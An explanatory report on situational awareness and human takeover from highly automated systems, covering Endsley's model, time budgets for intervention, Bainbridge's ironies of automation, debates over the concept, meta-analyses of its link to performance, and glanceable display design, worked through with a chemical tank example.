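# Situational awareness at a glance and human intervention in highly automated systems

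## What a person must know before taking over from an automatic system

Situational awareness, also called situation awareness, is a person's grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next. Military pilots were early users of the term, and researchers now apply it wherever a machine does most of the work while a person stands by, including in chemical plants, power stations, airliners, trains, partly automated cars and, more recently, groups of AI agents that carry out programming tasks. The machine usually runs without help, but the person is needed when an anomaly occurs, meaning any departure from expected behaviour that may require somebody to act. After hours of watching, that person must work out the state of the system and act in time.

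Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared it with managing a human staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. It repeatedly measures and corrects the process, while the person sets the goals, watches, and occasionally adjusts something. Sheridan and Hennessy described the person's part as a cycle of five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the experience so as to plan better. *Automation*, a short essay by Sheridan, lists six steps, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The extra step is useful because a person can see that something is wrong without knowing what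 to do about it.

### A tank that should hold steady

Suppose a pump in a chemical plant feeds liquid into a tank at a constant rate and an outlet drains it at the same rate, so the amount in the tank should hold steady. An operator looks after this tank and a good deal of other equipment from a control room. The display shows that the tank is 60% full and that the level is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. The flow into the tank is normal.

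In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with machines, gave the definition of situational awareness that most later research uses. It has three parts: perceiving the elements of the environment "within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning, and projecting their status into the near future. At the tank they look like this:

- Perception: the tank is 60% full and rising.
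- Comprehension: liquid is coming in as usual and the tank ought to be steady, so the outlet must be blocked.
- Projection: 40 points of room remain, the tank gains 2 a minute, and it will overflow in 40 ÷ 2 = 20 minutes.

(AI researchers also use "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test, which is a separate subject.)

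Endsley calls these parts levels, and IEEE's *Situational Awareness* explains that each level depends on those below it. An operator can go wrong at a lower level without being obviously careless. One who misreads 60% as 50% will expect the tank to fill in 25 minutes instead of 20. One who reads the number correctly but blames a faulty gauge will send for an instrument technician and let the tank fill.

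Situational awareness is limited mainly by attention and working memory, according to Endsley (1995), in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*. Experience eases both limits. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, give the example of air traffic controllers. A novice has to search for each piece of information and put the pieces together, while an expert picks out the few that matter and infers the rest. But an expert may overlook an aircraft whose type does not match the one on its flight strip, the slip of paper that describes each flight, because the expert thinks they already know what is there.

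### What a glance can supply

Information is available at a glance if a person can get it from a display within a few seconds, without searching or calculating. Perception seems the most likely part of situational awareness to meet this standard, but whether it does depends on the display's design. If the screen shows a tank's level only as "60%", the operator must look twice and subtract to learn that the tank is filling. An arrow and a rate beside the number make this unnecessary.

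Comprehension is harder to put on a screen. A display can make a mismatch between inflow and outflow easy to spot by setting them side by side, but the operator must already know that the two should match. If the plant were filling the tank on purpose, the same mismatch would be expected. Projection is hard to display for a similar reason. A computer can print "full in 20 minutes", which the operator can read at a glance, but the figure assumes that nothing else changes. Suppose a second pump, as strong as the first, is due to start in five minutes. The tank will be 70% full by then and will gain 4 points a minute afterwards, so it will overflow 12.5 minutes from now. Unless the designers fed the pump schedule into the display, only an operator who remembers it will get the right answer.

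A glance could supply nearly all of perception and some of what comprehension and projection require. Those two also depend on knowing what the system is for, how its parts affect one another, what is normal today, and what the automation is doing. The last of these is easy to forget. If an automatic controller has already opened an emergency drain, a rise of 2 points a minute is worse than it appears. Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out that a complex control system often hides activity at other levels from the supervisor. This is efficient when all goes well, but in an abnormal situation it can make the state of the system very difficult to assess. They thought an ideal system would give the supervisor all the information appropriate to a decision and no more, in the most understandable form. It would also draw attention to conditions such as failures, and suggest courses of action or show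 where each would lead.

Green and colleagues recommend a goal-directed task analysis to identify the information a person needs for each decision. Researchers interview people who know the job, list their goals and the decisions each goal involves, and then write down what a person must perceive, comprehend and project to make each decision. The tank operator's list might have a dozen items and would leave out most of what the plant's sensors record, because situational awareness requires knowing only what matters to the task at hand.

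### The time condition

Good awareness is of little use if it arrives after the overflow. A person can prevent the harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond ≤ time budget.

The time budget runs from the first available warning to the moment when action comes too late. That moment is the overflow, not the last instant when closing a valve would still help, because the left-hand side already includes the system's own response.

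The first four terms follow the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) method for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task in an emergency. In that method, detection means noticing cues or gathering information, and understanding means combining that information with what the person already knows about how the system works. Decisionmaking covers choosing and adapting a plan, and action execution means carrying out the plan on a physical component. The NRC adds coordination between teams, such as a control room and workers elsewhere in the plant, which can take additional minutes. The last term in the condition is the time the equipment takes to respond, such as the time a valve takes to close or a heavy vehicle takes to stop after the driver brakes.

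Here is how the 20 minutes might go at the tank. The times are invented.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Tank at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator, busy elsewhere, looks at the tank display | 5 | 70% |
| Understand | The operator compares the flows and rules out a faulty gauge | 4 | 78% |
| Decide | The operator chooses to shut the inlet | 1 | 80% |
| Act | A colleague walks to the inlet valve and starts to close it | 6 | 92% |
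| System responds | The valve closes fully and the flow stops | 2 | 96% |

The total is 18 minutes, which meets the condition with 2 minutes to spare. With the second pump running, the tank overflows at 12.5 minutes, 5.5 minutes too early, while the colleague is still on the way to the valve. A better display and a well-placed alarm might cut noticing to half a minute and understanding to one minute. The total would then be 10.5 minutes, soon enough even with the second pump. But a display can't shorten the 8 minutes it takes to walk to the valve and operate it. If the budget were 7 minutes, the tank would overflow even if the operator understood the situation immediately.

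Real times also vary from one occasion to the next, which is why the NRC treats both the time required and the time available as probability distributions. Suppose that the operator's total averages 18 minutes with a standard deviation of 3, following a bell curve. It will then exceed 20 minutes about one time in four, although the average looks safe. The NRC combines this chance, P<sub>t</sub>, with the chance P<sub>c</sub> that the person gets something wrong even with enough time:

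P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

If P<sub>c</sub> is 2% and P<sub>t</sub> is 25%, the overall chance of failure is about 27%, nearly all of it from lack of time. In other cases, the risk may come mainly from confusion. The NRC's three basic influences on error are whether information is available and reliable, whether the situation is familiar, and how complex the task is. The NRC also notes that a person's sense of urgency may not match the real situation. An operator who expects to have 20 minutes sees no reason to hurry, even if a problem with the second pump is about to shorten that time.

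When a person would need more time to take over than is available, the usual remedy is to stop relying on the person. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a properly designed automatic shutoff at a high tank level is more reliable than an operator who closes valves by hand after an alarm. The Institute describes a plant where the only safeguard against overfilling a tank was one employee, who watched the levels carefully and ordered just enough solvent to reach 85%, a limit not recorded in any procedure. When Sheridan and Hennessy wrote, nuclear plants already divided the work partly by urgency. Electronic systems triggered emergency measures such as injecting coolant in extreme cases, while people did the follow-up and handled less threatening failures themselves. Such automatic measures aim to bring the system to a safe state, such as a shutdown or a controlled stop,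 that it can enter without human help.

### Levels of driving automation

The same choice arises in cars, where SAE International, an engineering society, rates driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 that is unrelated to Endsley's levels. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and correct the car at once, with or without a warning. At level 3 the car does all of the driving under stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the person may look away but must still respond to an obvious mechanical failure or a takeover request, a signal by which the system asks a person to resume control. A level 4 car also drives itself only under stated conditions, but if it cannot continue, it reaches a safe state without anyone's help. The scale describes who is responsible for what, and a higher number does not mean that a car drives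 better. A level 2 driver's time budget starts when a hazard first becomes visible, while a level 3 driver's often starts with the request, when the driver may know nothing about the traffic outside. At level 4 safety no longer depends on a person meeting the time condition.

### How researchers measure awareness

Awareness cannot be observed directly, and performance is a poor measure of it. Green and colleagues write that good awareness makes a good outcome more probable but does not guarantee one. An operator may shut the right valve by luck, or may fully understand a blockage but find the valve stuck. Researchers therefore try to measure what a person knows separately from what the person achieves, although some dispute whether the concept is sound enough to measure.

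The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers freeze a simulation at random moments, blank the displays and ask the participant questions about all three levels, such as how full a tank is, why it is filling and when it will overflow. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulation, and the score is the share of correct answers. Endsley (1995), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, examined in two studies whether the pauses alter the awareness being measured and found that they were not intrusive. The need to pause rules out using the method in most real operations, such as flying an aircraft.

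Other researchers ask questions while the task continues. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM, participants are alerted that a question is waiting and accept it when their workload allows, and the researchers time how long a correct answer takes. The displays stay in view, so a participant who does not remember the answer but knows where to look can still do well. SPAM is therefore closer to measuring awareness at a glance than SAGAT, which measures what people hold in memory. Green and colleagues cite reviews in which the two methods were reliable and predicted performance about equally well. Both need questions written for the particular job, which requires a task analysis first.

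Self-ratings are much easier to collect. In the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. Critics object that these ratings largely measure mental workload. According to Green and colleagues, SART scores predict performance only weakly, and one review found that they do not predict how people do on objective questions. The basic problem with any self-rating is that people may not know what they missed. The tank operator who never noticed the rise, for example, has no reason to report a low score.

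Eye tracking avoids the interruptions and the reliance on opinion. A camera records where a person looks, when and for how long, so researchers can tell whether the operator looked at the tank display and how soon after the rise began, but not whether the operator understood what it showed. Green and colleagues consider the method promising but want more research before they recommend it. Driving researchers often measure takeover time instead of awareness. This is the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. This single number covers most of the left-hand side of the time condition, but a driver can grab the wheel quickly without understanding anything about the road.

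## Why watching leaves a person unprepared to act

The time condition assumes that an operator who notices trouble can understand it, decide and act at a normal pace. An operator who has run the tank by hand all morning probably can, but one who has watched a computer run it for a year may not be able to. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation could increase the problems with human operators that designers hoped it would remove.

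Designers who regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support. The operator usually still has to watch that the automatic system works properly and, when it doesn't, take over or call somebody more experienced. According to Bainbridge, people are bad at this kind of watching, and doing it for long makes them bad at taking over.

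### What fades while the computer is in control

Manual skill deteriorates without use. Earlier studies compared beginners with experienced process operators as they moved a process from one steady value to another. The experienced operators made as few adjustments as possible and brought the process quickly and smoothly to its new value, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Experienced operators have a finer sense of how far to move a control and when, and this sense suffers most from lack of practice. An expert who has only watched for a long time may therefore perform like a beginner.

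A rusty operator also has trouble interpreting how the process responds. Suppose the operator tries to bring the tank from 80% back to 60%, and the level drops to 50%. The operator may struggle to tell whether there is a second fault or they closed the inlet too far. Each correction then calls for another, which adds work. People usually take over because something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so at that moment they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average.

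Operators also need to know the process well enough to improvise a response. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching would be enough, because operators would not understand or remember much theory without practical exercises that showed them whether their ideas worked. She reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

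Even a highly skilled operator has to build up knowledge of the current state afresh. For an operator in control, this knowledge is mostly a set of predictions and half-made decisions, such as "the second pump starts in five minutes, so I should open the outlet before then", and includes very few raw readings. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who must take over from a computer in a hurry gets no such period and has to act on minimal information. At the tank, 15 minutes of orientation would use up three quarters of the 20-minute time budget. A single blocked outlet may take less time to understand than the whole plant those operators were taking in, but their habit suggests how long they thought they needed.

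Bainbridge thought it was impossible for a watcher to stay alert and keep their knowledge of the system fresh. She cited laboratory research on vigilance, beginning with Norman Mackworth's in the 1940s, as evidence that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. An automatic audible alarm therefore has to detect rare abnormalities. But then somebody must notice when the alarm itself fails, and an operator will not closely watch a system that has worked acceptably for a long time. Some plants made operators write down readings at regular intervals, but this did not solve the problem because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

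Even an alert operator may be unable to check the computer's decisions. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than a person, yet asks a person to check that it is doing so. If engineers can fully specify the decisions, the computer will make them faster than the operator, weigh more variables and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check them one by one in real time. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable. If they don't, it is unclear whose judgement should prevail, since the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Where a person must check the details, she wanted the computer to use methods, and work at a speed, that the person could follow, even if that made it less efficient.

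The argument that operators cannot check automatic decisions is stronger for some decisions than for others. An operator needn't recalculate a valve setting to see that a tank is about to overflow. Checking is hopeless mainly when a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late, and automatic control can itself create that situation. For example, if a tank's outlet slowly clogs, a controller may compensate by opening the outlet valve wider, so the display shows a steady level of 60% all morning. Once the valve is fully open, the level starts to climb, and the operator takes over a tank with no margin left. Bainbridge said that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure in this way. She recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and also monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

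She also described the remaining job as very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities it demands. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Running it manually would have given the operators good practice.

### Matching the response to the speed of the failure

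Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Systems that a person or machine must keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight, are more difficult. For these, she proposed a rule based on how fast a failure develops.

| Speed of the failure | Who responds | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A few seconds, with no earlier warning | An automatic system | Reliable equipment, whatever the investment |
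| Slower, but too fast to diagnose first | A person with thoroughly rehearsed responses | Frequent practice on a realistic simulator that covers every category of failure |
| The process can wait for several minutes | A person who first works out what is happening | Time to check and think |

Engineers should not build a plant that can fail within seconds if the consequences would be unacceptable and they cannot provide a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge's example of a plant that can fail this quickly was a pressurized water nuclear reactor. Monitoring the process closely would not help an operator, because nothing changes before the failure for them to notice. Human reaction time is the limit, and better training or displays cannot shorten it much.

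Rehearsed responses remove most of the time an operator needs to understand a problem and decide what to do. Suppose the tank operators have practised closing the inlet at once whenever the level rises unexpectedly past 75%. They can do this without knowing the cause, then look for the blockage while the level holds still. Bainbridge called this buying time. It is risky if a failure falls outside the rehearsed categories. If another part of the plant depended on liquid from the tank for cooling, for example, closing the inlet could make matters worse. Some failures also require more actions than a person can perform in the time available, so the system must do some automatically and leave the rest to a highly practised operator.

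Bainbridge suggested that operators get this practice by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that was impractical, by using a simulator. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures can't cover such faults either, and companies expect operators to handle what the procedures leave out. Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions are incomplete. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

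One of her ironies concerns displays that can be read at a glance. Memory research suggested that people retain information better the more they think about its meaning. Operators might therefore learn less about how the plant works from a display that makes its state effortless to take in, and they need that knowledge to comprehend an unfamiliar event and project what will happen next. She offered this as speculation and accepted that such a display always helps people react quickly.

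Bainbridge recognized that automation can help people. She cited research by Ephrath and Young in which manual control gave better results for a single control task, but an autopilot did better in a complex cockpit simulator. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal conditions outside the aircraft but more deeply during emergencies in the aircraft, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think. Automation seems most useful to people who are overloaded, and her criticism of it is most convincing when people have almost nothing to do until they are suddenly overloaded.

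### How people fall out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they no longer control a process directly and have lost track of its state. Endsley traced this condition to three changes that automation causes. First, people become less vigilant because they come to trust the system and look at it less. Second, they process information passively. An operator who decides to open a valve has to think about why, but can watch a computer open it without thinking. Third, they get poorer feedback. An operator who turns a valve by hand can feel it sticking, but after clicking on a picture of the valve may see only that the computer has sent the command.

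Bainbridge describes skill and knowledge decaying over months or years, but the changes Endsley describes can all affect a fully trained person within one shift. More simulator time would not be enough to prevent them. A designer would have to restore the missing feedback or give the person some active part in the work. Endsley's account also predicts which kinds of automation should do the most damage, and experimenters have tested these predictions by making the automation fail without warning.

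If a controller has been right 10,000 times in a row, an operator with a dozen other things to look after has good reason to look elsewhere, so it would be hasty to blame the operator for reduced vigilance. Endsley (2017) called the resulting problem the "automation conundrum". *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Endsley's conclusion that more reliable automation reduces people's vigilance and their awareness of the system's status, which makes them less able to intervene effectively when it fails.

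More reliable automation can still make a plant safer overall, even if it makes the operator worse at catching failures. In an invented example, a controller fails once in 100 hours, and the operator, who is used to failures, misses 5% of them. That leaves one unhandled failure every 2,000 hours. Engineers then improve the controller so that it fails once in 10,000 hours, but the operator has almost stopped watching and now misses half of the failures. Unhandled failures now occur once every 20,000 hours, a tenth as often as before, even though the operator is ten times as likely to miss each one. If the operator initially misses 5% of failures, any improvement that cuts failures by more than a factor of 20 must reduce the number that go unhandled, because the miss rate can rise at most 20-fold, to 100%.

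If designers calculate the risk beforehand by combining the new failure rate with the old 5%, they will expect one unhandled failure in 200,000 hours, which is ten times too optimistic. They might then leave out an automatic shutdown that the true figure would justify.

### Whether lost awareness explains anything

Some researchers think it is a mistake to describe situational awareness as something people can lose, with bad results, as this report has done so far. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon and thought it drew attention to how closely perception, decision and action depend on one another and on the environment. He objected to treating awareness as an object inside the person that causes the person's behaviour. If an investigator asks why an operator missed the rising level, and answers that the operator had lost situational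 awareness, the explanation is circular. Flach called the concept, when used as a causal explanation, a "simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that would hold up research.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to these criticisms in 2008. They cited many experiments that measure awareness through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and they insisted that awareness is distinct from performance. Where awareness is measured, this does avoid the circularity. An operator's SAGAT score from before the overflow does not depend on whether the tank later overflowed, so researchers can test whether the score predicts the overflow, and they could find that it doesn't. After an accident, though, there is usually no such score, so the investigator infers the loss of awareness from the outcome, and Flach's objection still applies.

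Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticized "folk models" more broadly, with complacency as their main example. They argued that these models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea down into specific things that researchers can measure. Calling an operator complacent does not show how often the operator looked at the gauge. They added that no evidence can prove such models false, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover. They recommended paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to the characteristics of performance.

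In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) argued that a "loss of situation awareness" is only the difference between what somebody knew at the time and what others know afterwards, which anyone can find in hindsight. He reported that 85% of the Australian air safety investigators' reports from 1996 referred to a loss of situational awareness, and he described a criminal case in which prosecutors used the phrase against an operator after two people had died. Researchers had introduced the term to improve equipment, but it had become a standard of care that an individual could fail to meet.

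Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rejected the charge that the concept of situation awareness could not be proved wrong. They argued that researchers can check what a person believes against a "ground truth", such as the actual level in a tank. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her own model and concluded that they rested on misunderstandings. For example, she replied to critics who found the model too static that it includes a feedback loop in which people gather information and act on their surroundings.

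These replies defend the research well but do little to answer Dekker's complaint about how investigators and lawyers use the phrase. Here Dekker and Hollnagel's preference for specifics seems right. If an investigator writes that the operator last looked at the tank display 14 minutes before the overflow, and that the display didn't show the rate of change, the designer has two things to work on. Writing that the operator lost situational awareness doesn't tell the designer what to fix, and it comes close to blaming the operator.

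A third group of critics keeps the concept of situational awareness but applies it to whole systems rather than only to individuals. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, distinguish models of individuals, teams and whole systems. Their own systems model, distributed situation awareness, counts knowledge "held by individuals, captured by devices, etc." as long as the system uses it for the task. They apply it to Air France 447, an airliner that crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. They say the aircraft's own systems were unaware of its airspeed, and the crew were then unaware of why the autopilot had disconnected and what control inputs the aircraft needed. An analysis of the pilots' awareness alone would leave out the earlier failure in the aircraft's systems. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a commentary on Dekker's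 article, argues in its subtitle that systems, not people, lose situational awareness.

Endsley answered in 2015 that inanimate objects are not aware of anything. A display may contain the right data, but data the decision maker does not know about are not part of anyone's situational awareness. She also worried that, under the systems view, awareness would count as sufficient if it existed anywhere in the system. Supporters of the systems view regard this as a misreading, because they are interested in how people and tools work together and do not believe that gauges are aware.

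Both views have merit, and Stanton and colleagues themselves recommend choosing the model to suit the problem. When one person has to take over, a reading on a screen helps only if it reaches that person within the time budget, so Endsley's narrower concept is more useful. When engineers want to know why the reading didn't reach the person, they have to look at the sensors, the alarm settings and any colleague who noticed the reading but didn't report it.

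### How well awareness predicts performance

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were right that data could contradict the concept, and researchers have since gathered a good deal of data. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021), psychologists connected with the US Army Research Laboratory, drew on 77 papers to combine 678 correlations between task performance and ten different measures of awareness. A correlation of 1 would mean that awareness predicted performance perfectly, and 0 that it didn't predict performance at all. The average was 0.26, and the plausible range for an individual result ran from −0.15 to 0.60. None of the ten measures averaged much above about 0.3, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

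Endsley had reached a much higher figure in her own review. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reexamined the papers she had used and found that the difference came largely from her method. She had given a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was positive and statistically significant, however many others were not. She had also left non-significant correlations out of her averages, reasoning that not every aspect of awareness is relevant to every measure of performance.

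This procedure makes a favourable result very likely. The typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a single test with 24 people comes out significant 41% of the time, but the chance that at least one of three does is

1 − (1 − 0.41)<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.79

Leaving out nonsignificant correlations also inflates the averages, because with 24 people a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant. Bakdash and colleagues could use 38 of the papers, which contained 241 correlations. The significant ones averaged 0.46, whereas all 241 averaged 0.29, and 92% of the 241 were below Endsley's average. Her reason for leaving some out is sensible in principle, since knowing the level in one tank should not predict how well somebody runs another, but a researcher has to decide which correlations are relevant before seeing the results.

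The figures are easier to judge when converted into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher awareness score also performs better. If awareness and performance scores both follow bell curves, the chances are as follows.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Differences in performance it accounts for | Chance of winning the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | Bakdash, low end of the range | 2% | 45% |
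| 0.26 | Bakdash, average | 7% | 58% |
| 0.29 | Bakdash and colleagues, all 241 results | 8% | 59% |
| 0.46 | Endsley's selection | 21% | 65% |
| 0.60 | Bakdash, high end of the range | 36% | 70% |

Chance alone would give 50%. A newer meta-analysis, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), covered 87 studies from 2000 to 2024 and described the association between situation awareness and task performance as moderate and positive. This does not necessarily conflict with the earlier work, which also found a positive link, of roughly medium size or a little less.

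The average may understate the importance of awareness, for two reasons. First, measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. If the awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.6, where 1 means free of error, an observed correlation of 0.26 would correspond to a true one of 0.26 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.43. Second, performance in automated flight can be good with minimal awareness, as Adams, Tenney and Pew pointed out in 1995 (cited by Stanton and colleagues). The autopilot flies well whatever the pilot knows, so the pilot's ignorance matters only when the autopilot stops.

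The correlation between awareness and success can be weak even when success requires awareness. Suppose that 100 operators face the blocked outlet. Ninety understand the problem, but only 36 of them prevent the overflow, because the valve is too far away for the other 54. The ten who don't understand the problem all fail. In this example, the correlation is only 0.25.

The same example shows why a low figure should lead a designer to consider more than the display. With a perfect display, all 100 operators would understand, and at the same success rate 40 of them would stop the overflow, four more than before. Putting a valve within reach could enable up to 54 more to stop it. Bakdash and colleagues similarly concluded that measures that improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. Saghafian and colleagues say that a person who oversees an automatic system needs the power to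 intervene as well as sufficient knowledge of how it works.

"The display shall give the operator good situational awareness" is therefore a poor requirement on its own. A supplier could meet it with excellent SAGAT scores and still deliver a plant in which most takeovers fail. Because results vary widely, a buyer also can't assume that what held for one system will hold for another. A better requirement would be that a stated share of operators bring the system to a safe state within the time budget, after a realistic period of watching and without warning of the test. Awareness scores are still worth collecting in such a test because they help separate the failures by cause. Operators who never understood that the outlet was blocked need a better display or more practice, while those who understood but ran out of time need a closer valve or an automatic shutoff.

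## Experiments on displays meant to be read at a glance

A display that operators can read at a glance has to suit what human eyes can do in a few seconds.

### What the eye takes in quickly

People see fine detail only in a patch about as wide as a thumb held at arm's length. Their eyes rest on one spot for roughly a quarter of a second before jumping to the next, so they can make about a dozen of these stops, called fixations, in three seconds. A control room screen may show a hundred readings, too many to check one by one in that time.

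People can find some things without searching. They spot a red mark among grey ones about equally fast whether there are five grey marks or fifty, and the same is true of a tilted line among upright ones. This "pop-out" effect disappears if the mark differs from its neighbours only in a combination of features, like a red triangle among red squares and grey triangles. In experiments that Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980, each additional item added about 0.03 seconds to such a search when the target was there, and more than 0.06 seconds when it wasn't. At that rate, finding the one symbol that matters on a screen of 100 takes about three seconds, and making sure that there is none takes more than six.

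People also grasp the gist of a scene in a fraction of a second. Mary Potter found in the 1970s that people given a brief description of a picture could usually spot it in a sequence, even at eight pictures a second. An experienced operator can probably tell just as fast that half the screen has turned red, though not which readings are involved.

Relations and rates take longer to see. To see that more liquid is entering the tank than leaving it, the operator has to look at the inflow, remember it, find the outflow and compare the two. Reading a rate from a bare number takes at least two looks. Operators can also easily miss a change that happens while they are looking elsewhere. *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) cites evidence that people often overlook even large changes and greatly overestimate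 their ability to spot them. Much of display design consists of making relations and rates pop out.

### Making a deviation stand out

The simplest technique is to keep the screen grey and use colour only for abnormal values. Vargas (2015), in *Evaluating Skill-, Rule-, and Knowledge-Based Design*, used a diagram of a crude oil unit that was entirely grey when nothing was wrong. A yellow triangle marked a low alarm, a blue upside-down triangle a high alarm, and a red square an extreme value, whether high or low. The different shapes help colour-blind operators, two of whom took part in the study. But coloured marks stand out only while they are rare. If 30 of 100 symbols are coloured, the operator has to search the display again.

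Showing a value against its normal range means the operator doesn't have to remember the range. A tank level of 70% means little by itself, but on a bar with a shaded band from 55% to 65% it is visibly too high. If designers scale a row of bars so that the shaded bands line up, normal readings form a straight line and a reading off the line stands out.

A trend line, which plots a value over time, lets the operator see a rate of change in one look. The difficulty is choosing how much time to show. On a graph 20 centimetres wide that covers 24 hours, the first five minutes of the tank's rise would occupy less than a millimetre. On a five-minute graph they would be obvious, but a leak that lowers the level by 5 points a day would look flat. The NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), also known as NUREG-0700, therefore recommends that trend displays be able to cover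 different lengths of time. Projected values should also look different from measured ones, for example by being dashed.

### An octagon that means normal

A shape display combines several readings into one figure. Suppose a designer draws eight spokes from a central point, marks one reading on each spoke and joins the marks. The distance of each mark from the centre is

r = 1 + (x − n) / 2m

where x is the current reading, n its normal value and m the difference between normal and the alarm limit. A normal reading gives r = 1, a high alarm 1.5 and a low alarm 0.5. When all eight readings are normal, the figure is a regular octagon, although one spoke may measure litres and another degrees.

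Say that the tank holds 5,000 litres, that 100 litres a minute normally flow in and out, and that the alarm limits are 50 litres a minute away from normal for each flow and 20 percentage points away for the level. The outlet then blocks completely. Five minutes later the outflow is zero and the level has risen from 60% to 70%, so the two spokes become

outflow: r = 1 + (0 − 100) / 100 = 0

level: r = 1 + (70 − 60) / 40 = 1.25

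If these spokes are neighbours, the octagon has a notch that reaches the centre and a bulge beside it. An operator can see at a glance that something is wrong, and one who has practised with the display may recognize the shape as a sign of a blocked outlet.

But if the level gauge has also stuck at 60%, the bulge never appears, and the shape is the same as the one a broken outflow meter would produce on a healthy tank.

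| | Blocked outlet | Broken outflow meter, nothing else wrong | Blocked outlet and stuck level gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow spoke | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Outflow spoke | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Level spoke | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Other five spokes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True level after five minutes | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The operator might reasonably conclude that one meter is broken, since that is the simpler explanation, and request a repair while the tank fills. Shape displays are most convincing for single faults that the operator has seen before, and two faults together can look like a different, harmless fault.

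A polygon can also mislead operators by staying regular when conditions are abnormal. If all eight readings drifted upwards by the same fraction of their margins, the octagon would grow but remain symmetrical. NRC guidance recommends regular, symmetrical shapes for normal conditions and asymmetrical ones for abnormal conditions, along with a reference outline of the normal shape. The outline is especially useful when a fault develops slowly, because the operator may otherwise get used to the distorted figure.

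### Putting physical laws on the screen

In 1989 Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente proposed a different starting point called ecological interface design. The designer works out which physical relations must hold in the process and draws them, rather than listing faults and choosing a signal for each. The display then shows when a relation fails, whatever the cause.

The designer begins by describing the plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical appearance. For the tank, the purpose might be to supply the next part of the plant at a steady rate. The lower levels are the balance of mass and energy, general functions such as storing and pumping, the actual pump, valves and vessel, and the location and appearance of this equipment. An operator can move down the levels to ask how something works and up to ask why it matters. Conventional control room screens mostly show equipment,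 so the operator has to work out the balances mentally.

Rasmussen also distinguished three ways people control a process, and an ecological display is supposed to support all of them. Skilled, automatic actions are easier if operators can act directly on objects on the screen. In familiar situations, the display should give each physical constraint a consistent visual cue, so that the operator can recognize the cue and apply a known rule. In unfamiliar situations, it should show how the plant works, so that the operator can reason about the problem.

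At the tank, the most useful relation is the mass balance:

change in contents per minute = inflow − outflow

A designer could draw the inflow as a horizontal bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, then join the ends of the bars with a line. The line is vertical when the flows match. If the outlet blocks, the lower bar shrinks to nothing and the line slants. If 100 litres a minute flow into a 5,000-litre tank and none flow out, the level should rise by 2 percentage points a minute. The display can show this expected rise next to the measured one.

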